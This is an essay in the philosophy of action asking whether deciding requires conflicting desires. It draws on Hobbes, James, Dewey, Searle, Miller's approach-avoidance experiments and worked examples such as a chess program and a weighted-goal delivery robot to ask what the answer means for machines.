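# Do intelligent agents need conflicting desires in order to decide, and what would follow for machines?

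## The question and the terms it needs

The conflict thesis is the claim that an agent can decide only if it has desires that conflict. It belongs to the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between doing something and having it merely happen. Psychologists, neuroscientists and economists have supplied many of the arguments about it. The thesis matters for machines because a designer usually gives a machine a single goal, or several goals ranked in advance. If the thesis is right, such a machine may compute an answer without deciding anything.

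A man leaves work late and reaches the station as his train is about to leave. He has not eaten since breakfast and wants dinner, but he also wants to be home before his daughter falls asleep, and the next train leaves in forty minutes. He looks at the food stalls and the clock, then runs for the train. Most people would readily call that a decision. If he were just as hungry but had no reason to hurry home, he would eat, and it would be less obvious that he had decided anything. The journey planner on his phone seems even further from making a decision. It compared every train that evening and put the earliest arrival at the top because a programmer had set it to rank trains by arrival time.

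Thoughts of this sort lead to an argument in four steps:

1. To decide is to settle between options.
2. Nothing needs settling unless the agent wants incompatible things.
3. A machine has only the goals its designer gave it, already ordered.
4. So a machine does not decide, and is not an agent.

There seems to be no standard text for the whole argument, and the writers who come closest tend to hold only one part of it. In a 1964 article, the economist James Buchanan came close to the move from step 3 to step 4. He was attacking the habit of describing a person by a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for what the person prefers. In a passage quoted in Sugden's *What should economists do now?*, he wrote that if this function is complete before the choice, "choice becomes purely mechanical" and "there is no weighing of alternatives". In another line, reproduced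 on the economics blog The Dangerous Economist (2022), he wrote that someone who knows his own wants could say that "a computer can make all of my choices".

According to Alain Marciano's *A Liberty Classics Book Review of What Should Economists Do?*, in Econlib, Buchanan objected that such a chooser lacks uncertainty, not conflict. In his view, people who are certain of what they want only carry out what their wants have already fixed, and an outside observer could work out the answer for them. The man at the station is certain of both his wants, yet they conflict. So Buchanan supports the idea that a complete ordering leaves nothing to decide, but not step 2. Sugden disputes the charge that predictable choosers are mere mechanisms. Over five years he had faced hundreds of choices between coffee and Coke and was fairly sure that he had never taken the Coke. Anyone could have predicted his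 next choice, yet each one felt to him like his own. His example concerns autonomy, which he takes to be a person's sense of causing her own actions. Whether he had anything to decide each time is a separate question.

A popular version of the argument leaves out economics. In *AI’s desire*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the writer imagines connecting AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to a smart speaker so that it asks passers-by for a game. He can imagine this, but he cannot imagine the program having a desire "to do this rather than that". The phrase combines two objections, that the program has no desires and that it has no rival desires, and only the second concerns conflict.

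### What "conflict" can mean

The phrase "wanting incompatible things" in step 2 covers situations that have little in common. Suppose nobody is waiting at home, and the man wants only the most filling meal that ten pounds will buy. One stall sells soup and another sells curry, and he can afford only one. He has one desire and two ways of satisfying it, which we can call a conflict of options.

Such conflicts are routine in research on action selection, the process by which an animal or a robot comes to make one movement out of many. *Embodied Intelligence*, which describes a computer model of the mind called LIDA, gives the example of a box that one can carry, push with the hands, scoot along with a foot, or push with the head while crawling. It treats competing desires as a separate reason why an agent has to select. The difference is harder to see in the vocabulary of ACT-R, another such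 model, where "conflict resolution" means picking one if-then rule from those that could apply, as *Hybrid framework of fatigue* explains. ACT-R selects the rule with the highest estimated utility, subject to some random noise, and this doesn't require a second desire.

On his actual evening, the man wants both to be at dinner and to be at his daughter's bedtime. These desires conflict because he cannot satisfy both in the circumstances. He has to choose because he has one body, which cannot be in two places. Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal identity and the unity of agency*, bases an account of the person on this fact. She asks the reader to imagine that the two halves of a brain disagree about what to do and that each sends its own orders to the limbs. The body then attempts contradictory things, and neither half succeeds until they agree. On Korsgaard's view, a person is one agent at a given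 moment because she must act and has only one body to act with. Work on robots describes the same constraint. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* concerns a robot whose controller is modelled on a group of structures deep in the brain. It sets out three requirements for good selection: the best-supported of several incompatible programs should win, it should have the motor system to itself, and the losers should not interfere.

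Movements can compete for control of the body even when an agent has only one goal. *Target-distractor synchrony affects performance in a novel motor task* (James, Bell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an animal that eats berries. Reaching for a nutritious blue berry instead of a poisonous red one is selection within a goal, while breaking off to return to the nest is selection between goals. The experiment tested selection within a goal. Fifty-five students used a stylus to follow a cyan line that jumped about a tablet screen, and in some trials they also had to ignore a red line. The red line generally slowed their first movement and sent more of those movements the wrong way, and it impaired performance more when it jumped out of time with the target. The students had a single aim in the task, but rival movements still competed. Hesitation in a person or a robot is therefore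 weak evidence of conflicting desires.

Another kind of conflict, residual conflict, remains when the agent has weighed everything and still has not ranked the options. The man at the station has none, because his daughter's bedtime easily outweighs the alternative, even if he is still hungry on the train. But suppose the alternative were the last visiting hour with his father in hospital. He may then go through every consideration he cares about and rank neither option above the other.

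The station example shows that whether step 2 is true depends on the sense chosen. If "incompatible things" means options, the step is nearly a truism, because a man with only one course open to him, or with time for both, has nothing to settle. If it means the objects of different desires, the choice between the soup and the curry is a problem for the step, since the man has one desire there and still seems to have something to settle. A defender could reply that a closer look would find more desires at the stalls, such as a desire for something hot or something quick. Or he could reply that finding the more filling of two meals is measurement and not settling, in which case the argument depends heavily on the word "settle" in step 1. If the step requires residual conflict, it implies that the man settled nothing when he ran for the train, since his own priorities already determined the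 answer. The same would be true of a great many ordinary decisions. Buchanan's remark about complete utility functions comes close to accepting that result.

Step 3 has to use "conflict" in the same sense as step 2, and ordering goals does not remove every sort of conflict. A complete order removes residual conflict, but it doesn't remove conflicts of options, because the journey planner still had trains to compare. Conflicts of desires are harder to deal with, because philosophers usually define the strength of a desire by what an agent would do in a conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) defines one desire as stronger than another if the agent would act on it, all else being equal, when the agent believes that it could satisfy either but not both. Calling a machine's goals "ordered" therefore predicts what the machine will do when they conflict, but not how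 often they will conflict. A utility function works in the same way. If the man's function gives 10 to the bedtime and 4 to dinner, it puts both desires on a common scale and ranks the train higher, but it still includes both desires.

### Desires and goals

Whether a machine could have conflicting desires depends on what a desire is. Roughly, it is a state that moves an agent towards bringing something about. A belief is true when it fits the world, whereas a desire is fulfilled when the world comes to fit it. Both are about something, a property philosophers call intentionality. The man's desire is about his daughter's bedtime, and his belief is about the timetable.

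Beyond this, theories of desire differ, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main ones. On the most widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act. Someone who desires dinner is disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring dinner about, and a machine could presumably qualify if it had beliefs. On a pleasure theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be so and displeased when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson, who defends such a theory, also holds that intentionality requires consciousness, which would rule out any machine that feels nothing. Timothy Schroeder holds that a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning, even if the creature can neither move nor feel. A program that learns from reward looks like a better candidate on this theory than a journey planner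 that never learns. Other philosophers tie desire to goodness. Some hold that to desire a thing is to believe it good, while Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that it is for the thing to appear good. Rats are a problem for these views, since they seem to want to get away from cats without representing anything as good. On holistic theories, a desire needs enough of these features together rather than any particular one. The choice among these theories can settle step 4 before the question of conflict comes up.

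Step 2 also depends on which desires count. The hungry man wants the curry only as a means to being full, so his desire for it is instrumental. His desire to see his daughter is intrinsic, meaning that he wants it at least partly for its own sake. If instrumental desires count, a man who wants the soup and also wants the curry has two conflicting desires, and conflicts between options become conflicts between desires just by being redescribed. The thesis stays interesting only if the conflict comes from different things the agent wants for their own sake.

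A goal is the outcome at which a system's behaviour is directed, whether or not the system desires it. In this sense, the journey planner's goal is early arrival. Usage in the literature varies. *Fully Autonomous AI*, a commentary from a computer science perspective, distinguishes the fixed, measurable quantity often treated as a goal in AI systems from a more abstract notion of goals. *Machine wanting* (2013) sets a stricter test. It argues that wants are physical things or events, that no chain of pure logic can end in one, and that a machine of pure logic would therefore be neither motivated nor goal-directed. If this is right, much of step 4 would follow without step 2, since a machine with no desires has none that could conflict. There is a separate dispute about whether a machine's goals can be original (its own) or only derived from its makers and users.

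### Deliberation and agency

Deliberation is the process of considering options before deciding. The man at the station deliberates for perhaps two seconds. Some philosophers have thought that deliberation is only appetites and aversions alternating until one prevails. Korsgaard allows that the strongest desire may in fact win, but she argues that people who deliberate do not see it that way. They regard themselves as something over and above their desires, which chooses among them and needs reasons for its choice. The strength of a desire may be one of those reasons, but counting it as a reason is different from letting the desire win.

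The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, very generally, as a being with the capacity to act. The standard theory explains an action as something the agent does intentionally, and explains doing it intentionally by the mental states and events that cause it. (Writers on action sometimes call this feature "intentionality", which is also the word for the aboutness of beliefs and desires.) The same entry allows that beings that cannot act intentionally may still be genuine agents. Step 4 uses a narrower notion of agency, the capacity to act on one's own goals, as opposed to merely behaving or serving as a tool. It makes two separate claims, that a thing does not decide and that it is not an agent. The second follows from the first only with a further premise, that a thing which never decides never acts on its own goals.

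### How much the thesis claims

On the strong reading, the conflict thesis means literally that an agent cannot decide without conflicting desires. One clear case of an agent that decides with a single desire would refute it. It would gain support if every proposed case turned out to contain a second desire that the description had left out. But if a defender infers the second desire from the fact that the agent decided, no case could ever count against the thesis. Both the desire and the decision therefore need independent evidence. Evidence for the desire could be that the agent would have acted on it if the rival desire had been absent, and evidence for the decision could be that the agent compared the options and committed to one.

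On the agency reading, a system can select an act without conflicting desires, but it cannot make the kind of decision that would make it an agent. The journey planner, on this view, selects trains but is not an agent. The reading can draw on Korsgaard, who holds that people come to regard themselves as unified agents partly because they have to choose among conflicting desires. However, her argument starts from the conflicts people actually have, and does not depend on the claim that a creature without them would not be an agent. The agency reading would gain support if some capacity characteristic of agents, such as taking a stand on one's own desires, appeared only where desires conflict. A person who wanted one thing wholeheartedly, and plainly acted on a goal of her own in pursuing it, would count against the reading. A machine full of conflicts that no one considered an agent would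 not, because on this reading conflict is necessary for agency but need not be sufficient.

On the design reading, an agent can decide without conflicting goals, but it does better or is safer with them. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, starts from research on human self-control, which finds that people hold many goals at once and have complex ways of handling clashes between them. He suggests that the interplay among goals may be critical to the design of autonomous systems and to their long-term safety and stability. To test this, one could build two systems with the same body and computing power, one with several goals that can clash and the other with a single measure to maximise, and compare how long they last, how much they get done and what damage they do. If the system with the single measure did as well on all counts, that would count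 against the design reading. If the system with several goals did better, that would still not support step 2, since a system can benefit from conflicting goals without needing them in order to decide.

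## A person pulled two ways

A woman stands at the back of a ten-metre diving platform. She has wanted to jump all summer, but the fall frightens her. She walks to the edge, looks down, steps back and, after a minute, walks forward again. Eventually she either jumps or climbs back down. Her desire and her fear concern the same act, whereas the man at the station wanted two things he could not have on the same evening. Cases like hers give the conflict thesis its best support, because she has something to settle and would stop hesitating if either the desire or the fear vanished.

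### Appetite and fear

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), traced this state of mind to small movements in the body. Walking, speaking and other voluntary movements start with a thought of where to go or what to do. He supposed that a slight motion begins inside the body before the movement shows, and he called this beginning endeavour. Endeavour towards a thing is appetite or desire, and endeavour away from it is aversion.

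The woman thinks of how proud she will be afterwards and feels an appetite for the jump. Then she thinks of hitting the water flat and feels an aversion to it. As she thinks of more good and bad consequences, appetite and aversion alternate. Hobbes calls the whole sequence "deliberation", and it lasts until the thing is "either done, or thought impossible". The last appetite or aversion before she jumps or gives up is her will, and the earlier ones were only inclinations. Hobbes counts only the last because, if the passing appetites made her jump voluntary, the passing aversions would make it involuntary, and the same jump would be both.

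Hobbes gives reason no special part in deliberation. Scholastic philosophers had defined the will as rational appetite, and he objects that nobody could then act voluntarily against reason. If the woman climbs down out of fear, she acts as voluntarily as if she had jumped out of pride. Other animals also alternate between appetite and fear, so "beasts also deliberate" and have wills. The account does not obviously exclude machines either. In the introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes asks why we should not say that watches and other automata have "an artificial life", although a kind of life need not include appetites.

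Hobbes makes alternation part of the definition of deliberation, as a defender of the strong reading would want. His other conditions concern the options. According to *How by Deliberation From Passions*, a chapter of his earlier *Elements of Law*, the act must lie in the future, and the person must have some hope of doing it or some possibility of not doing it, so nobody deliberates about what is bound to happen.

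Hobbes is less clear about whether an agent could have a will without deliberating. *Leviathan* defines the will as the last appetite in deliberating, which suggests that a creature with one unopposed appetite has no will. But in a dispute with Bishop John Bramhall, published as *Of Liberty and Necessity* in 1654, Hobbes considered a man who acts without deliberating because he sees no reason to doubt the consequences. He called the act voluntary, because a single appetite is also the last one. So Hobbes thought that conflict was necessary for deliberation but not for voluntary action. The strong reading can survive this, because a man who acts on his first thought has compared nothing, and a defender can say that he acted voluntarily without deciding.

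Hobbes says that foreseen consequences produce these appetites, which raises a bigger difficulty, because one desire can make some consequences of an act attractive and others frightening. For example, a patient who wants only to live may have to decide whether to have an operation that will probably cure her but might kill her. The prospect of a cure draws her towards the operation, and the risk of death drives her away from it. She fits Hobbes's description of deliberation exactly, yet her appetite and her aversion are both instrumental, since they come from the same desire to live.

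Real patients also dread pain, want to see their children grow up and worry about money, as a defender could point out, but these desires aren't needed to explain why this patient is torn. The same act might save her or kill her. Hobbes himself says that the person with the surest view of the consequences deliberates best, which suggests that much of deliberation is prediction. Being torn over a single act is therefore weaker evidence of conflicting desires than the diving platform example suggests. The woman on the platform probably does want both the thrill of the jump and an unhurt body for their own sake, but her hesitation alone doesn't establish that.

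### How one side comes to prevail

Hobbes calls the last appetite the will but doesn't explain why that one came last. Leibniz's *Theodicy* (1710) offers an explanation. Every good attracts the will to some degree and every evil repels it. Leibniz calls these separate pulls antecedent wills and says the final will results from the conflict among them all, much as a body pushed from several sides takes a course that combines the pushes. A diver cannot jump halfway, so a combined course is a poor model of her choice. Leibniz's comparison to compressed air in a glass vessel fits her choice better, because the air presses on every part of the glass but breaks out at the weakest point.

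Leibniz applies the first comparison to God, who never hesitates and knows everything. In his sense, wills can conflict without alternating over time, and even perfect knowledge of what is best doesn't remove the conflict. Similarly, a complete ranking of a machine's goals doesn't remove the conflicts between them. However, Leibniz is describing how several inclinations produce one will. He doesn't argue that a being with only one inclination would have no will.

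In the chapter on the will in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James began with the case in which nothing competes. He thought the bare idea of a movement is enough to produce it unless some other idea holds it back. Someone deep in conversation after dinner will keep taking nuts from a dish without resolving to. When ideas check one another, the movement stops and the person deliberates. The person decides, in James's sense, when the original idea finally prevails or its rivals extinguish it.

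On this definition a decision ends a conflict, so James comes close to the strong reading. But he is speaking of ideas, and rival ideas can serve a single desire, as the patient's do. He also describes a conflict that ends without a decision. A man lying in a warm bed on a freezing morning knows he has to get up, but the thought of the cold keeps him there. After a while he starts thinking about the day ahead, forgets the cold, and finds that he has got up. James believed that people more often than not get up this way, with no struggle or decision. The woman on the platform might likewise find herself in the air without having decided.

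John Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) makes the strongest claim of the three. People mostly act from habit, he argued, until a habit and a fresh impulse block each other. They then rehearse the rival actions in imagination, where a mistake can still be undone, and choose when one is attractive enough to get them moving again. Dewey thought that a person who deliberates already has several preferences and that choosing turns them into one, rather than creating a preference out of indifference. On that account, a creature with no competing preferences would have nothing to choose.

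Whether this amounts to the strong reading depends on what the preferences are for. A walker who finds her usual bridge closed has a blocked habit. She imagines the longer road and the muddy path, feels some pull towards each, and picks one. If she wants nothing except to be home soon, Dewey's description still fits her, but her competing preferences are for two means to one end, like the soup and the curry. (Deliberation about means has its clearest example in a chess program with one goal.)

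### When neither side prevails

A conflict of desires may also continue indefinitely. In the 1940s the psychologist Neal Miller developed a model of animals that are both attracted to a place and afraid of it. He assumed that the tendencies to approach and to avoid both grow stronger as the animal gets nearer, but that avoidance grows faster. More hunger strengthens the tendency to approach at every distance, and more fear does the same for avoidance. When the two tendencies compete, the animal follows the stronger one.

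Suppose, for example, that at *d* paces from the goal, the approach strength is 10 − *d* and the avoidance strength is 14 − 2*d*.

| Distance *d* | Approach, 10 − *d* | Avoidance, 14 − 2*d* | What the animal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 | goes forward |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | goes forward |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | stalls |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | backs away |
| 0 | 10 | 14 | backs away |

The strengths are equal when 10 − *d* = 14 − 2*d*, which gives *d* = 4. An animal farther out than that moves in and an animal closer than that moves out, so both stop at four paces. This depends on avoidance having the steeper slope. If the two formulas were swapped, the lines would still cross at four paces, but the animal would not settle there. An animal slightly nearer would run all the way to the goal, and one slightly farther off would leave.

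The model also fits the diving platform. Suppose *d* is the woman's distance from the edge, and friends in the pool shout encouragement, which adds 2 to the approach strength everywhere. She now stalls at two paces, where each tendency has a strength of 10, up from 6 at the point where she stalled before. She is closer to jumping but also more frightened. If her friends had instead reassured her and reduced the avoidance strength by 2 everywhere, she would have stalled at the same spot with each tendency at 8.

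To test these ideas, Miller and his colleagues trained hungry rats to run down an alley to food, then gave them electric shocks at the food. When the rats returned to the start, they ran partway and stopped, often moving to and fro around the stopping point. Hungrier rats came closer to the food, and rats that had received stronger shocks stayed farther away. In experiments reported in 1948, Judson Brown measured the two tendencies separately, using different rats for each, by putting the animals in a harness and recording how hard they pulled. The pull towards food was only somewhat stronger near the food than far from it, whereas the pull away from the place of the shock was very strong nearby and almost absent at the far end. Miller thought that fear changed more steeply with distance because it depends on the sight and smell of the place, while a rat carries its hunger with it. If so,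 a fear that travels with the animal need not change more steeply than hunger, and animals in conflict need not always stop partway.

A stalled rat has two conflicting desires, if rats have desires, but it has not decided anything. Hobbes would have to say that it is still deliberating, since it has neither reached the food nor come to think that it can't. Conflict is therefore not sufficient for a decision. This doesn't refute the conflict thesis, which is only that conflict is necessary. But it does count against an idea that makes the thesis attractive, that conflict drives an agent to decide. In the model, a rat without fear runs straight to the food, and fear only adds the delay.

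In the model, a stall ends when the strengths change. The rat gets hungrier, or the woman gets cold and embarrassed, and one line rises above the other. It isn't obvious that this amounts to a decision either. Anyone who thinks deciding is something the woman does, beyond the rise and fall of her motives, needs to explain what she adds.

### Searle on inconsistent desires

According to a library catalogue's description, John Searle's *Rationality in Action* (2001) shows how absurd it is to claim that rational decisions always start from a consistent set of desires. That claim is part of what Searle calls the classical model of rationality. In *The Classical Model of Rationality and its Weaknesses* (2002), he traces the model from Aristotle's view that people deliberate only about means, through Hume and Kant, to modern decision theory. He grants that these writers differ a great deal, and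 he thinks Hume stated what they have in common most clearly.

In a review of *Rationality in Action*, Douglass lists six claims that Searle attributes to the model. The first three are that beliefs and desires cause rational actions, that rationality is a matter of obeying rules, and that it is a separate faculty of the mind. The fourth is that weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgement, happens only when something is wrong with the mental states that lead up to the act. The fifth is that nobody has a reason to act that is independent of desire, and the sixth is that a person's basic desires have to be consistent before rationality can operate. Taken strictly, the sixth claim would mean that the woman on the platform cannot reason about her jump until she loses one of her two conflicting desires.

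Searle sees nothing irrational about her, and he argues for this by comparing desires with beliefs in a chapter of the book that appeared in Spanish as *¿Por qué no hay ninguna lógica deductiva de la razón práctica?* (2011). Nobody can knowingly and consistently believe both that something is so and that it is not, but Oedipus can consistently want to marry Jocasta and want not to. He may want to because she is beautiful and clever, and want not to because she snores and cracks her knuckles, so he doesn't have to think of her under two descriptions, as his bride and as his mother. The same trait might even both charm and exasperate him. Such desires also don't combine into a desire for the impossible, since Searle says that he wants, at the same moment, to be in Berkeley and to be in Paris, without wanting to be in both at once.

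He explains the difference by saying that a belief commits a person to its truth, and incompatible beliefs cannot both be true. A desire, however, is not defective as a desire if it is never satisfied.

Searle then makes the stronger claim that even someone whose basic desires are consistent will have good reasons to form inconsistent ones. For example, he wants to go to Paris, and the best way is to fly, so he wants to fly. But he also wants to avoid nausea and terror, and flying causes both, so he wants not to fly. Even a passenger with no fear of flying will want to avoid the expense, the queues, the food and the shared armrest. Searle says he does not know how to prove that this holds for every set of desires, but that examples are easy to find.

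The examples prove less than Searle needs. Each starts from at least two basic desires, one for Paris and another for comfort or money. Searle can call them consistent because free and pleasant flights would satisfy both. On the actual trip he cannot satisfy both, so they conflict in the sense that matters for the conflict thesis. A person with only one basic desire is a better test, and the patient who wants only to live shows that such a person can have reasons on both sides. This supports Searle's claim about inconsistency but weakens the conflict thesis, because it shows that having reasons on both sides doesn't require a second basic desire.

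A supporter of the classical model might say that the traveller simply prefers Paris with discomfort to staying at home in comfort. Searle accepts this but argues that such a preference is typically the result of practical reasoning, not its starting point. A rational person doesn't need to rank all her desires before she deliberates. This gives some support to Buchanan's complaint about complete utility functions. If ranking desires is a large part of human deliberation, a designer who installs a finished ranking has done that part for the machine. The machine may still have to work out what each option would lead to, which was the patient's whole problem.

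It is hard to tell how necessary Searle thinks conflict is. In a single paragraph he writes that practical reason essentially involves deciding between conflicting desires and other incompatible motives, and then that practical reasoning typically does. The catalogue description is weaker, with rational decisions "often" being between conflicting reasons. Kaufmann (2005), in *Self-in-a-Vat*, a critique of the book, reports a much stronger view, that reasons "are nothing but conflicting and incompatible ends" that the agent has to evaluate. According to lecture notes on the book's first chapter, *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses*, he holds that inconsistent reasons are "common & inevitable".

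Searle's arguments give good grounds for the weaker claims that any rational being with an ordinary life will have inconsistent desires, and that a theory of practical reason that ignores them leaves out the hard part. But even if such conflicts are inevitable over a lifetime, they need not be present in every decision.

Searle also thinks that things other than desires can conflict. In one of his examples, a professor is obliged both to teach his class and to give a lecture elsewhere that he promised a year ago. In another, a man who orders and drinks a beer has a reason to pay for it, even if he finds no desire to. According to Metapsychology's review of *Rationality in Action*, Searle thinks human deliberation differs from a clever chimpanzee's partly because humans can recognise motives other than desires. If he is right, a person with one desire and one contrary obligation has a conflict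 to settle, but the conflict thesis as stated implies that she cannot decide, because she has only one desire.

*Rational action entails rational desire* (2003) disputes Searle's claim that reasons of this kind are inherent in the concept of rationality, and argues that a workable theory would centre on rational desire instead. A defender of the conflict thesis could similarly say that the drinker pays because he wants to be honest or to avoid a scene. The conflict would then be between desires again, provided there were independent evidence of the extra desire.

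### The gap between reasons and decision

On Searle's account, intentions cannot conflict the way desires can. A host may tell a guest that she would like him to leave and would also like him to stay, but she cannot sensibly order him to do both. Orders and intentions exist to bring about actions, and nobody can perform two incompatible actions at once. So the woman may reach the edge wanting to jump and wanting not to, but she cannot consistently intend both. This suggests that deciding means going from desires, which can conflict, to an intention, which cannot conflict in the same way. But the desires need not actually conflict, since a woman with no fear of heights also has to go from wanting to jump to intending to jump.

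Searle holds that a person's desires and beliefs are never enough to make her decide and act. He calls the shortfall "the gap", and Douglass's review distinguishes three places where it occurs: between deliberating and deciding, between deciding and starting to act, and between starting a long action and finishing it. In each place, the earlier stage does not provide sufficient causes for the next. If a desire were sufficient, Searle thinks, the person would be acting under compulsion, like an addict. He takes weakness of will as confirmation. People resolve to do something and then don't, which he considers "as common as wine in France", and he sees no need to suppose that an overwhelming desire stopped them.

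Searle uses the gap to explain what the woman adds to her motives. Her fear and her desire don't determine her decision, so she has to make up her mind. But this makes conflict less important than it looked. If a desire is never sufficient by itself, then a person with a single unopposed desire also has to make up her mind. According to the catalogue description of Searle's book, rationality requires a choice among rational and irrational options. Someone with one desire can have such a choice, because she can always fail to act on it.

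Searle's critics have mostly attacked the gap itself. Searle says we experience it when we decide and feel nothing forcing us. Douglass replies that we never experience causes as sufficient, so we could hardly notice that they are insufficient. He suspects that people instead feel the need to decide now, or nervousness about deciding, which is very plausible for someone on a diving platform. He also asks whether other animals have gaps, since Searle allows them some rationality, and what would happen to rationality if the gap were an illusion. Searle admits it may be one, but he still says rationality extends exactly as far as the gap does.

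Kaufmann attacks Searle's account of causes and leaves aside his theory of rationality, including what he says about conflicting aims. Searle suggests that quantum indeterminacy in the brain might leave room for free decisions. Kaufmann answers that billiard balls are also made of particles that obey quantum mechanics, yet their paths are predictable. Even if a person's motives left the outcome open, it would not follow that a self settles it. Habits, skills or something in the surroundings could do so instead. The woman at the edge might have trained herself to go on a count of three, or someone behind her on the ladder might shout at her to hurry up.

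## A chess program with one goal

A defender of the conflict thesis can always suspect that the patient who wants only to live has other desires in the background. That is harder to suspect of a chess program, because its programmers specified its goal. The program has one goal, a good result in the game, and it still has to choose a move.

Most chess programs choose moves by search and evaluation. The program searches by trying out moves on an internal board, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those. It evaluates by giving a number to each position where the search stops. Suppose one move allows two replies, leading to positions worth 0.9 and 0.3 to the program, and another allows replies leading to 0.6 and 0.5. A sensible opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the program. The first move is therefore worth 0.3 and the second 0.5, so the program plays the second.

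A typical position allows about 35 moves, so the next two moves by each side can be played in about 1.5 million ways. No program can search every line from the start of the game to the end, so it has to estimate how most positions will turn out. Some programs express the estimate as chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Chess involves no randomness, so these chances reflect only what the program has not been able to work out.

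### Three moves

Suppose the program has three candidate moves and scores a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, as chess tournaments do. To get the expected score of a move, it multiplies each result's score by that result's probability and adds the products. For move A this gives 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × ½ + 0.20 × 0 = 0.65.

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw is worth ½ | Value if a draw is worth 0 | Value if a draw is worth 1 |
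|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.65** | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.625 | **0.60** | 0.65 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.30 | **0.95** |

With tournament scoring, the program plays A. If only wins count, it plays B, which wins most often and also loses most often. If a draw is as good as a win, it plays the cautious C. If a win is worth 1 and a draw *d*, A is worth 0.50 + 0.30*d*, B is worth 0.60 + 0.05*d* and C is worth 0.30 + 0.65*d*, so A is best when *d* lies between 0.4 and about 0.57. If the programmer used football's three points for a win and one for a draw, a draw would be worth a third of a win, and the program would play B.

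The program has one goal, and the three moves are alternative means to it, like the soup and the curry. It compares them and commits to one, which we can count as evidence of a decision without presupposing conflict. If the program does decide, then deciding doesn't require conflicting desires, and the strong reading is false.

A defender might argue that the scoring itself contains two goals, to win and to avoid losing, which conflict when the program compares B with C. The expected score always equals half the chance of winning plus half the chance of not losing, which for A is half of 0.50 plus half of 0.80. But the version that counts only wins has just one goal, and it still has to compare B's 0.60 with A's 0.50. The argument also proves too much, because anyone could use the same method to divide a student's desire for a good mark out of a hundred into a hundred desires, one for each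 mark.

### Deliberating about means

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people deliberate about what contributes to an end, not about the end itself. A doctor, for example, takes health as his end and deliberates about how to bring it about. If several treatments would work, he looks for the easiest and best. If only one would, he works out what it requires, and what that requires in turn, until he reaches something he can do now.

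The chess program searches forwards from the moves it can make and the doctor works back from health, but both take the end as fixed and look for the best means. Aristotle defines choice as a deliberate desire for something in our power, so the doctor who settles on a treatment is a central example of someone who chooses. Conflict appears elsewhere in his account, in people whose appetites oppose what they have chosen. He says that those who give in act on appetite and not on choice.

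Doctors sometimes have to deliberate about ends, for instance when a treatment would prolong a patient's life but make it miserable. Searle objected to the classical model partly because it leaves such cases out. But a defender of the strong reading has to go much further and say that a doctor who cares only about a cure decides nothing when she spends an hour comparing two drugs. Aristotle gives less support to the claim that the program itself chooses, since he thought that children and other animals act voluntarily but do not choose.

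### How several desires become one ranking

A program with one goal can rank its moves by how well they serve that goal. An agent with several desires needs something more, as Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) showed for planning programs in *A Logic of Relative Desire*. Such programs usually treated a goal as a division between desirable and undesirable states. If the man at the station wants dinner in this sense, then dinner without the bedtime is at least as good as the bedtime without dinner. But he also wants the bedtime, so the reverse is true as well, and the two outcomes are equally good. Doyle and colleagues proved that, for any number of independent goals, this method can distinguish complete success, partial success and total failure, but treats all partial successes as equally good.

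They proposed that to desire something is to prefer having it, other things being equal. The man then prefers dinner to no dinner whether or not he gets home in time. This ranks having both above having only one, and having only one above having neither, but it doesn't determine which he should give up.

Designers often fill this gap with weights. Suppose a delivery robot can take a ramp or a corridor, and its designer scores each route out of 10 for speed and for the charge left in the battery. The ramp scores 9 for speed and 3 for charge, and the corridor scores 5 and 8. If speed counts for 70 per cent, the ramp gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 and the corridor gets 5.9, so the robot takes the ramp. If speed counts for 40 per cent, the ramp gets 5.4 and the corridor gets 6.8, so the robot takes the corridor. With the same routes and goals, the robot switches to the ramp when the weight on speed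 rises above about 56 per cent.

The designer has to combine the goals before the robot plans, because combining finished plans can go wrong. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a rat that wants a large cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the large cheese and a small pink one in another. If the rat averaged its best routes for the two situations, it might walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. If it combined its goals first, it would collect all three.

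Weights are only one way to get a single ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences behave like the maximisation of one number, however the agent came by them. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known chances, as the chess moves do. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four axioms it requires:

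- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent is different from having no preference at all, which would break this axiom.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries equally with a third does not change which one the agent prefers. If there is a one in ten chance that a power cut will end the game as a draw whatever the program plays, this should not affect its ranking of the moves.
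- Continuity: if one outcome lies between a better and a worse one, there is some gamble between the better and the worse that the agent finds exactly as good.

Given continuity, the ½ for a draw means that the program is indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing.

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order as the agent does. Only the function's zero point and the size of its unit are arbitrary. If a win, a draw and a loss scored 3, 2 and 1, A would be worth 2.3 and the other two moves 2.25, and the program would play exactly as before. Abel and Ho conclude that such numbers get their meaning only from the preferences they represent.

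The theorem does not show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, and psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices depart from them. It also doesn't establish which outcomes an agent should prefer, or that the agent has any numbers in its head. More important for the conflict thesis, it doesn't establish how many desires an agent has, since one utility function can cover two, as the man at the station's did. Having a utility function also doesn't show that an agent never had anything to settle, since a person who was torn between work and family can have one after settling her priorities.

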